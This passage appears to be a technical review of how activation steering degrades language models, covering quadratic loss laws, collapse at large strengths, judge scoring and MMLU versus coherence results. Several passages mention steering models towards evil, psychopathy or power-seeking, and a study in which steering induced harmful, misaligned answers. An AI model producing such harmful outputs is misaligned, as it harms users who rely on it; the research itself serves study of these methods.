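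For helpfulness, they used 100 MMLU questions from each of three subjects: international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of the correct letter was highest near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides. The fitted λσβ was between 0.33 and 0.66, while measuring the noise directly gave 0.1 to 0.4, a closer match than for behaviour. At a steering strength of 2.5, where the behaviour had already reversed, they judged the loss modest. Near zero, though, a parabola and a gentle straight slope differ by only a point or two, which is hard to detect with 100 questions.

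They also tested the chat model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that require writing whole passages of code. Performance again peaked near zero steering strength and fell roughly quadratically, by different amounts for positive and negative strengths.

### What the upper bound leaves open

The theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, and so a lower bound on the loss, which means it can show that strong steering must do damage but not that weak steering does little. A model whose probability of a correct answer fell from 0.9 to 0.2 at α = 0.1 would still satisfy the theorem. The bound's quadratic shape is no evidence against such a fall, because the proof discards a linear term in deriving the squared one.

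The bound is also loose in the range where people would want to use it. The table assumed t = 1, but Wolf and colleagues obtained values of at most 0.5. With t = 0.5, the bound for the same question starts at 0.95, above the true value of 0.90, and does not drop below 0.90 until α is about 2.8. Up to that point, it allows a small gain, no change or any loss. The bound can also fail on a given question, because the noise may raise or lower the correct answer relative to every alternative. The theorem holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80 per cent for ten likely tokens and 50 per cent for a question with four options.

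Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives only an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value only for questions the model was already very likely to get right. Their evidence that weak steering causes little capability loss is therefore the measured parabola.

### A law for small strengths

A theory has to calculate the loss itself to show that it is small. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this for cross-entropy in a simplified model without layers. In this model, each context in the training data has its own freely adjustable vector, and one matrix turns that vector into logits. Steering adds αv to the context's vector, where v is a difference of means.

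Because the matrix is linear, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant that is the same for every token and has no effect. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in the comparison contexts. For a joy vector, M should be large for "laughter" and close to zero for "the". Adding αM to a logit multiplies the token's weight by exp(αM), so the steered probability is

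p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / E[exp(αM)]

where p(z) is the unsteered probability and E is the average over tokens under p. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p_α(z) over the tokens that actually occur. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

−log p_α(z) = −log p(z) − αM(z) + log E[exp(αM)]

Suppose that tokens occur exactly as often as the unsteered model predicts. Averaging over them and subtracting the unsteered cross-entropy leaves

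rise = log E[exp(αM)] − αE[M]

For small α, the first term is αE[M] + ½Var(M)α², plus smaller terms in α³ and beyond. The two linear terms cancel, and what remains is

rise ≈ ½Var(M)α²

The full theorem averages this variance over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs.

A two-token example shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and M = +1, and the other has probability 0.1 and M = −1. Then E[M] is 0.8, the variance of M is 0.36, and the formula gives a rise of 0.18α².

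| Strength α | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rise | 0.294 | 0.059 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 | 0.035 | 0.110 |
| Formula | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.045 | 0.180 |

At a strength of 0.1, the formula is nearly exact, and perplexity rises by less than 0.2 per cent. The formula is noticeably off at 0.5 and a poor approximation at 1. In the exact figures for a strength of 1, pushing towards the rare token does almost three times as much damage as pushing towards the common one. The formula gives equal results for both directions because α² doesn't depend on the sign. Asymmetry of this kind might help explain why adding and subtracting the same vector reduce MMLU scores by different amounts, but nobody has tested this on those sweeps.

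The variance also indicates where steering raises cross-entropy most. If all the plausible next tokens have the same M, as the digits in an arithmetic answer probably do under a joy vector, their relative probabilities stay the same and cross-entropy does not rise. The rise is large where the model splits its probability between tokens that differ in the attribute. Users often want steering to change the output in those places, so the rise reflects some of the intended effect as well as damage to unrelated abilities.

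### Why weak steering can still help or hurt a benchmark

The linear terms cancelled because the derivation used the same probabilities for the model and for the text. When these differ, the curve has a slope at α = 0:

slope = average M under the model − average M in the text

A little steering lowers the cross-entropy if the text contains more of the steered attribute than the model expects, and raises it if the text contains less.

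Taimeskhanov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. This is realistic in their simplified setting, where training brought the loss down to 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317. They argue that large language models come close too, because they memorise much of their training data. For the slope to vanish, only the two averages of M have to match across all contexts, which is a weaker condition. Training should push a model towards such a match on its training text, because any remaining slope there would be an easy way to reduce the loss. The slope need not vanish on a benchmark with different wording or subject matter, or on web text after further training has turned the model into a chat assistant.

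A modest mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual token frequencies can outweigh the quadratic term. In the two-token example, suppose the common token occurs 95 per cent of the time but the model gives it a probability of 90 per cent. Steering at α = 0.1 then lowers the cross-entropy by 0.008. The cross-entropy is lowest at a strength of about 0.37, where it is 0.017 lower than without steering. If the common token instead occurs 85 per cent of the time, steering at 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by 0.012, about seven times the rise on text that the model fits.

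This is a simple explanation for why a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting documents about weddings. There is even less reason to expect benchmark scores to peak at zero steering strength, because training on text does not directly maximise them. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), some low-strength interventions improved off-target scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. This is true for text that the model already fits, but not for every test.

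### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the prediction on eleven language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured cross-entropy while steering at early, middle and late layers towards concepts such as joy, impoliteness and medicine.

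In every model, cross-entropy followed a U shape around zero steering strength, then levelled off at large strengths. A quadratic fitted over a wide range of strengths, like von Rütte and colleagues', is therefore reliable only near the middle of that range. MMLU accuracy also fell as steering towards "evil" got stronger.

These results support the law's predicted shape more than its predicted steepness. The theorem predicts the U's steepness from the variance of M, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this coefficient fits the simplified model. For the language models, they report only that the curves are U-shaped. A U centred slightly to one side of zero would also be easy to miss on a coarse grid of steering strengths.

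The same theory predicts an S-shaped rise in the target concept, which agrees with the tanh curve in Wolf and colleagues' bound. The curves had this shape more often than not, though they were cleaner for joy than for lying and more erratic at early layers.

### The same law in a full transformer

A real transformer has many non-linear layers between the steering vector and the output, and it does not fit its data perfectly. Both difficulties become manageable if we replace the loss with the distance between the steered and unsteered predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. For any text, the KL divergence is therefore lowest at α = 0, and a smooth curve has zero slope at its lowest point.

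*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the quadratic term of the divergence for a vector added just before the output matrix of a real model. The term is half the variance of the change in the logits, as in the simplified model. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to any layer. For a small enough push, the remaining layers act almost like a single matrix, so the change in the logits is still proportional to α and the divergence to α².

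The quadratic term depends on the direction of the push as well as its length. Wang and colleagues ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how much a push of fixed length changes the predictions. The size of this change fell more than a million-fold within the first few hundred directions. Two vectors with the same relative strength η can therefore change the predictions by very different amounts, even at the same layer.

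A small divergence also gives the kind of guarantee that Wolf and colleagues' bound could not. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the change in any outcome's probability to the square root of half the divergence. In the two-token example at a strength of 0.1, the divergence is about 0.0018, so no probability can change by more than about 3 percentage points. The common token's probability goes from 90 per cent to 91.7 per cent when α is positive and to 88.1 per cent when it is negative.

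These changes are proportional to α, because the square root undoes the square. So even weak steering can raise or lower the probability of the right answer on a single question roughly linearly with α. The average over a benchmark stays flat only if gains on some questions offset losses on others, as they would if the vector acted like random noise. Such offsetting is plausible for a harmlessness vector and a law exam, but much less so when the test is closely related to the steered attribute, as the ETHICS benchmark was to Sauter and Schirmer's moral vectors.

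The guarantee also weakens as answers get longer. Entesari and colleagues show that the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text the steered model has written so far. They caution that the quadratic approximation is local and may be inaccurate for large interventions. Even where it is accurate, a divergence of 0.0018 per token adds up to 0.9 over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability that the answer has some feature, such as a correct conclusion, to change by as much as 67 percentage points.

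## Why does strong steering make the output break down?

The quadratic law describes the loss only at small strengths. As α grows further, cross-entropy climbs more slowly and then levels off, because the model's predictions settle into a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt. The text usually becomes unusable well before cross-entropy levels off, but the reasons are less certain.

### The limit at very large strengths

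Before each layer reads the residual stream, a transformer normalises it, which means rescaling it to a standard length. It does so once more before the output matrix turns the stream into logits. If a user adds αv at layer 13, layer 14 still receives a vector of standard length, however large α is, so the amount that layer 14 adds back to the stream stays within a fixed limit. The same is true of every later layer. At the end, the stream is

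h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered stream at the steered layer and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Only αv grows without limit. After the last normalisation only the direction of the sum matters, and that direction approaches v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α increases

logits → LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit then depends only on how well its row matches the steering vector.

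Suppose the sum h + R(α) has length 100, and v has length 1 and is at right angles to that sum. At α = 100, the prompt and the vector contribute equally to the direction of the stream. At α = 1,000, the part that depends on the prompt is a tenth as long as the part that doesn't, and at α = 10,000 it is a hundredth as long.

If the user also adds the vector at every generated token, the model ends up drawing every token from the same distribution. A model that always picks the most likely token would then repeat one token forever. On a four-option test, it would give the same letter every time and score about 25 per cent if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

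A fixed distribution predicts ordinary text badly, but stronger steering can't make it any worse, so cross-entropy levels off. This doesn't happen in the simplified model behind the quadratic law, because that model has no normalisation. In the earlier two-token example, the rise in cross-entropy approaches 0.2α − 0.11, which is about 1.9 at α = 10 and 19.9 at α = 100.

Joy was one of twelve concepts whose likeliest next tokens Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded at α = 200. The words for five of the others included:

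| Steered concept | Likely next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Medical | cardiovascular, neurological, clinical, patients |
| Maths | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Evil | horrifying, destruction, murderous, deadly |
| Apathetic | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
| Lying | absurd, ridiculous, thieves, truth, spiritual |

Drawing words repeatedly from the medical row would produce medical vocabulary without grammar. The words for lying are only loosely related to lying, perhaps because lying depends on whether a statement is true rather than on particular words. The tokens also matched the concept less closely when the researchers steered early layers.

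### Why most tokens peak and then fade

The simplified model also describes what happens on the way to the limit. In it, steering multiplies the weight of token z by exp(αM(z)), and M(z) is high for words typical of the concept. Taking the logarithm of the steered probability and differentiating it gives

rate of change of log p_α(z) = M(z) − (average M under the steered probabilities)

A token z gains probability as long as its M(z) is above the current average of M. Stronger steering raises that average by moving probability towards tokens with high M, so the token's probability peaks when the average reaches M(z) and then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising throughout, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling.

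Here is an invented example for a joy vector, with four possible next words and probabilities in per cent:

| Next word | M | α = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gloomy | −1 | 40 | 26 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| quiet | 0 | 50 | 54 | 49 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| pleasant | 1 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| joyful | 2 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 49 | 79 | 92 |
| Either happy word | | 10 | 20 | 36 | 75 | 95 | 99 |

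The probability of "quiet", which is unrelated to joy, peaks at about α = 0.5, while that of "pleasant" peaks at about 1.7. Unrelated tokens peak earlier because the rising average reaches their lower M first. Between α = 1 and α = 2, happy words become more likely than others, but the model still has several words to choose from. By α = 4, it outputs "joyful" nine times out of ten, whether or not the word fits the sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the useful middle range a "sweet spot". The peaks fall at different strengths for different prompts, so the best strength for one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

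The last row of the table shows why the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve even though the probabilities of individual words rise and fall. Every happy word has a higher M than every other word, so the happy words as a group always gain more probability than they lose. This argument treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for abstract concepts.

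In the real models, they plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most rose, peaked and fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would become most likely under strong steering. These tokens generally had extreme values of M when they steered the final layer, but generally did not when they steered intermediate layers.

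### Why judged trait scores fall when the theory says they should rise

In this theory, more steering always makes the target concept more likely. But in Bas and Novak's sweep, most judged trait scores fell again at high strengths. This may be because a judge cannot give a high trait score to incoherent text, though the evidence only partly supports this explanation.

Some scoring rules guarantee that measured steering success falls when answers become incoherent. In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), any answer that the judge finds incoherent scores zero for steering strength. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as a success only if it is harmful and also scores above 50 for coherence. All 313 answers passed the coherence test at α = 1, 63 passed at α = 3, and 4 passed at α = 5, so the success count at α = 5 could not exceed 4, however harmful the other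 answers were. Only one answer counted as a success at α = 1, but that was because the steering was too weak.

Bas and Novak asked their judge about the trait and about coherence in separate calls, so no rule about coherence lowered their trait scores. The judge may still have given garbled answers low trait scores because it found no trait in them. This would fit the results for the minority of traits that kept improving with stronger steering. Most of these involved formatting, such as writing in capital letters, which is recognizable even in nonsense.

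The curve is different when the judge is lenient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, and the concept probability then usually kept its S shape. In a later version for "evil", they gave the judge bare strings of cruel words as examples of text that should count. The theory and the judged scores therefore conflict partly because they measure different things.

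Other judges have also credited traits in broken text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) includes two answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model steered to be corrigible, or willing to let people change it. The answer at α = 2 was fluent and scored +5 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to +5. The answer at α = 10 got the lowest possible fluency score, yet the judge gave it +3 for corrigibility. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that, for most concepts, high strengths maximised the concept score while the output degenerated. Its judge was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which may give high scores more readily than the GPT-4.1 that Bas and Novak used.

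A sweep in *Genesis Steering* (2026) shows both stages. The figures below are for one vector with negative strengths:

| Strength α | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers showing the behaviour (%) | 12 | 34 | 67 | 87 | 65 | 16 |
| Degenerate answers (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 87 | 100 |

If both rows describe the same answers, at least 52 per cent of the answers at α = −10 were degenerate but still counted as showing the behaviour. At α = −12, where all the answers were degenerate, only 16 per cent counted.

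Sometimes the concept actually becomes rarer in the output. For some layers and concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a range of strengths at which the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, so the model produced fewer words related to the concept. A judge is right to give such output a low score.

A curve can also dip because the judge scored earlier answers too high. When a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was steered towards evil, concept probability rose, dropped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge wrongly counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and most of it disappeared when the judge was given more precise instructions. A fall in a judged score can therefore mean that the trait is gone, that the judge can no longer recognise it, or that the earlier scores were too high. Only reading the answers can show which explanation is correct.

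### Leaving the region the model can decode

The limit explains what the output becomes at extreme strengths, but text often breaks down at lower strengths, where the prompt still affects it. A common explanation is that ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small part of activation space. This region, often called the activation manifold, is thin and possibly curved. The later layers were trained on activations from this region, and a large steering vector pushes activations outside it.

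Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. For each prompt they take two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, from which Xu and colleagues compute two scores:

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

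Suppose the unsteered model gives the positive review a probability of 0.02 and the negative one 0.08. Preference is then −1.4 and utility is −2.2. If moderate steering changes the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.02, preference rises to 1.1 and utility falls slightly to −2.4. If strong steering changes them to 0.0003 and 0.0001, preference is still 1.1, but utility falls to −7.8 because almost all of the probability is now on other text.

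Utility here is the likelihood of two particular answers. It isn't benchmark accuracy, and it doesn't directly measure whether the output makes sense, because a model that gives neither answer could be writing gibberish or a good review in different words. The definition also assumes that a model's ability to do the task is independent of which answer it prefers.

To model the damage, Xu and colleagues introduce a decay factor D, which is close to 1 while activations stay near the manifold and shrinks towards 0 as they move away. With α for the strength (the paper writes m), their formulas are

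preference log-odds = (kα + β)D(α) + b

utility log-odds = β′D(α) + b′

Here k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and β, b, β′ and b′ are constants. Steering has two effects on preference: it pushes directly towards the concept through kα, and it weakens that push through D. Utility has only the second, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector doesn't point towards or away from doing the task well. The decay factor is

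D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before the damage becomes serious, and p sets how quickly D then falls.

In the simplest case, k = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and the other constants in the preference formula are zero. Preference is then α / (1 + α²/4):

| Strength α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
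| Decay factor D | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Preference log-odds | 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Preference rises almost linearly at first, peaks at α = 2 and then falls. Preference at α = 4 is the same as at α = 1, but D is a quarter as large. If this model is right, there is no reason to choose a strength beyond the peak, because a weaker one gives the same preference with less damage.

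With the other constants unchanged, the curve peaks at √(L/(2p − 1)) if p is above ½, levels off if p is exactly ½, and rises indefinitely if p is smaller. In the measured curves, preference typically followed a straight line at steering strengths near zero, then bent and flattened instead of collapsing. Preference scores involve no judge and no generated text, so this suggests that much of the fall in judged trait scores comes from the poor state of the generated text.

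### How much the fitted curves show

Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They used questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, along with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They tested difference-of-means vectors, trained vectors and small changes to the weights. Most of the fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the measurements (R² above 0.95).

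A close fit is weak evidence because the formulas are flexible. Xu and colleagues allow α₀, L and p to differ between positive and negative strengths, which gives six adjustable numbers. The preference formula adds three more, for a total of nine, and the utility formula adds two, for a total of eight. Many other smooth curves with a bend on each side would fit almost as well, whatever caused the bends. Xu and colleagues also infer D from the same curves that D is supposed to explain, without measuring how far the activations are from the manifold.

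They ran a harder test by taking the curves fitted to one set of questions and applying them unchanged to new questions from the same data set. For the difference-of-means vectors, the R² values were:

| Model and data | Preference, fitted | Preference, new questions | Utility, fitted | Utility, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
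| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A negative R² means the curve predicts worse than a flat line through the average of the new measurements. The utility curves carried over well to the new questions in five of the six cases, so the damage done by a given vector looks fairly similar across questions of the same type. The preference curves carried over less reliably. When Xu and colleagues refitted the curve to the new psychopathy questions for Gemma, R² was 0.89, so the formula could still describe the data, but only with different parameter values.

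Utility was sometimes highest at a small non-zero strength. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activations may not lie exactly on the manifold for utility. This fits poorly with their account, which defines the manifold by the activations that ordinary inputs produce. A simpler explanation would be a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the wording of the prepared answers, like the one that gave cross-entropy a non-zero slope at zero strength.

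### Testing the explanation directly

Even the weakest steering moves activations outside the set of natural activations, so leaving that set cannot be enough to break a model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has practically no chance of producing another.

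They checked this on three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. The nearest match was usually still the original token, even at high strengths, so the vector had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another. Since weak steering does little harm, any explanation based on the manifold has to depend on how far the activations move from it, or in which direction.

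In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether the region an activation passes through affects the output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday. They then moved the activation from one day to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps, once along the loop and once along the straight line that ordinary steering would take.

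Along the loop, the model's answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes received more probability than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the predictions strayed from those the unsteered model makes, added up along each path:

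| Task | Along the manifold | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Both paths started and ended at the same points, so the difference must come from the activations in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the predictions change in the natural order. The paths they found lay closer to the curve through the averages than a straight line did.

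This is good evidence that unnatural activations cause unnatural predictions, but only indirect evidence about strong steering. The straight line connects two natural activations through the inside of the loop, whereas a large α pushes an activation far beyond all the natural ones. The experiment also covers only next-token predictions for concepts with an obvious order, and nobody knows whether a trait such as sycophancy has a comparable curve.

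Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tested the idea on open-ended text. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations from a language model so that it learned what natural activations look like. After adding the steering vector, they mixed noise into the activation and used the diffusion model to remove it. This moved the activation back towards the natural region while keeping most of the steering.

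If leaving that region damages the text, this correction should make it more fluent, and it did in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues compared answers with and without the correction at equal concept scores, so the gain in fluency did not come from undoing the steering. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation (a relative strength η above 1). In the 1-billion-parameter model, diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results.

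The correction delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it. When the 8-billion-parameter model was steered towards an evil persona, fluency was 34 out of 100 at a strength of 2 without the correction and at a strength of 3 with it. The diffusion model may have learned the natural region imperfectly. It also corrects each token's activation separately, so it cannot repair activations that look normal individually but do not belong in the same sentence.

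## Do accuracy, perplexity and coherence fail at the same strength?

Accuracy, perplexity and coherence do not fail at the same strength. In sweeps by Izawa and colleagues, written answers became incoherent at strengths where MMLU accuracy had barely changed. Another group found that steering lowered MMLU accuracy by up to 18 points. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the answer format, because a model is steered far less when it answers with one letter than when it writes a paragraph of reasoning.

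### Coherence can collapse while MMLU stays level

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). They added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at every token of the response. For each persona, the model answered 20 questions under ten system prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They also measured MMLU accuracy, output perplexity and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

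MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5 per cent for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the written answers were incoherent. The exception was hallucination, perhaps because a vector that encourages made-up facts directly interferes with answering exam questions. IFEval scores declined modestly, and at higher strengths than those where coherence collapsed. This may be because IFEval uses a program to check requirements such as word count, which a meaningless answer can still meet. Output perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence.

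Sample answers from Qwen show how quickly coherence can drop. In both cases the system prompt already asked for the persona, so steering pushed the model further toward it.

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous: trait | 88 | 91 | 87 | 69 | 56 |
| Humorous: coherence | 78 | 46 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Loser: trait | 54 | 89 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Loser: coherence | 90 | 71 | 59 | 53 | 37 |

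By α = 2, the humorous answer, which is supposed to explain recycling, is mostly the word "like". The loser answer at α = 2.5 is long-winded but still readable. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that makes some sense but rambles scores 50, and a defeatist who makes excuses tends to ramble. Some of the drop in coherence is therefore a style change that the steering was meant to produce. Izawa and colleagues also noticed that answers with low coherence often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas.

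In their check against human ratings, three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 92 per cent of the time about which was more coherent. But each pair matched an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The judge can evidently tell good text from bad, though nobody checked whether a smaller fall, such as from 90 to 75, reflects real damage, and locating the onset of loss depends on falls of that size.

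Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one, for all six personas in both models. Izawa and colleagues suggest that amplification pushes a model towards text it would rarely write, while suppression pushes it towards its usual neutral manner. The other measures did not reliably show this asymmetry. Output perplexity rose about equally in both directions in Qwen, but rose more under amplification in Llama, roughly in line with coherence. In a later conference poster, Izawa and colleagues added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and again concluded that general benchmarks do not predict the asymmetry.

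Most of the CAA vectors, and two of Sauter and Schirmer's three, showed the opposite asymmetry on MMLU. Those studies used different vectors, so the results don't contradict each other. But a direction that looks safe on MMLU may still make writing worse.

### A study in which accuracy fell sharply

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The user types a request such as "be humorous". Auto Steer then generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and chooses new activation values for those features.

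The researchers tested 14 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects. They compared Auto Steer with an unsteered model, with a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and with Auto Steer and the prompt together. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy (%) |
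|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy was 17.8 points lower than without steering and 19.9 points lower than with prompting. For the 70B model, the gaps were 12.1 and 13.5 points. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer recovered some of the lost accuracy and coherence in both models. For summaries, by contrast, Braun and colleagues had found that steering plus prompting damaged the text more than steering alone at the same strength.

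The averages combine very different results for individual behaviours. On the 8B model, accuracy under Auto Steer was about 61 per cent for the concise, diplomatic and persuasive behaviours, close to the unsteered score, but 33 per cent for emotional, 32 per cent for humorous and 25 per cent for educational. With 171 questions per behaviour, the margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, far too small to explain the gap between the two groups. Prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce average accuracy, so Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours themselves.

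They tested only Goodfire's default strength. That default may be a small push for "concise" and a very large one for "educational", in which case the range across behaviours partly reflects differences in effective strength. Testing this has become harder because Goodfire has deprecated its demo interface and API, according to a notice dated February 2026 on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

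### Why the two studies disagree

Answer length is the most likely reason for the difference. Sprejer and colleagues' models had to write a chain of reasoning under steering, and the damage adds up over the tokens, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory. If each steered token has a 0.2 per cent chance of making the answer fail, a two-token answer fails 0.4 per cent of the time and a 300-token answer 45 per cent. Izawa and colleagues do not describe the format of their MMLU answers, but such stable scores would be surprising if the model had to reason at length in text that had already become incoherent.

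The effect on accuracy also depends on where steering begins. Izawa and colleagues steered only response tokens, so the model processed each question without steering. A transformer predicts the first response token from the last prompt token, so if the response begins with the answer letter, steering that starts at the first response token cannot change that letter at any strength. The scores did change slightly, so either some answers came later in the response or steering started one position earlier. Sprejer and colleagues do not say which tokens Auto Steer affected.

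Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, since the answer could be predicted from the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning began. If that also holds for MMLU, steering that starts with the response comes too late to affect the model's choice of answer, although it can still stop the model from stating it.

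Sprejer and colleagues required the model to mark its final answer with a tag and counted a missing tag as an error, so accuracy could fall even if the model still knew the answers. They report that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text, but not how many were missing. Losing the tags from a random 28 per cent of answers would have been enough to lower the 8B model's accuracy from 64.1 to 46.3 per cent with its knowledge intact. On the 70B model, losing 14 per cent would have been enough to explain the drop.

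Counting untagged answers as wrong also weakens the evidence that incoherence destroys reasoning. Coherence and accuracy correlated at about r = 0.30 across individual answers in both models, so coherence accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in correctness. Answers with coherence near 1 were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for those rated 5. The scoring rule itself produces some of this relationship. If half of the least coherent answers had no tag, the other half must have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, about as often as the unsteered 8B model. A missing answer is still a failure for someone who needs one, but it doesn't show that the model has lost knowledge.

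Strength alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups steered hard enough to make the text incoherent. The 8B model's average coherence of 2.2 is close to the rating scale's "minimal" level. However, Sprejer and colleagues rated the coherence of the exam answers, whereas Izawa and colleagues rated answers to open questions and ran MMLU separately. Izawa and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model that answers open questions incoherently can still choose correct answers on MMLU, but not that incoherent reasoning leads to correct answers.

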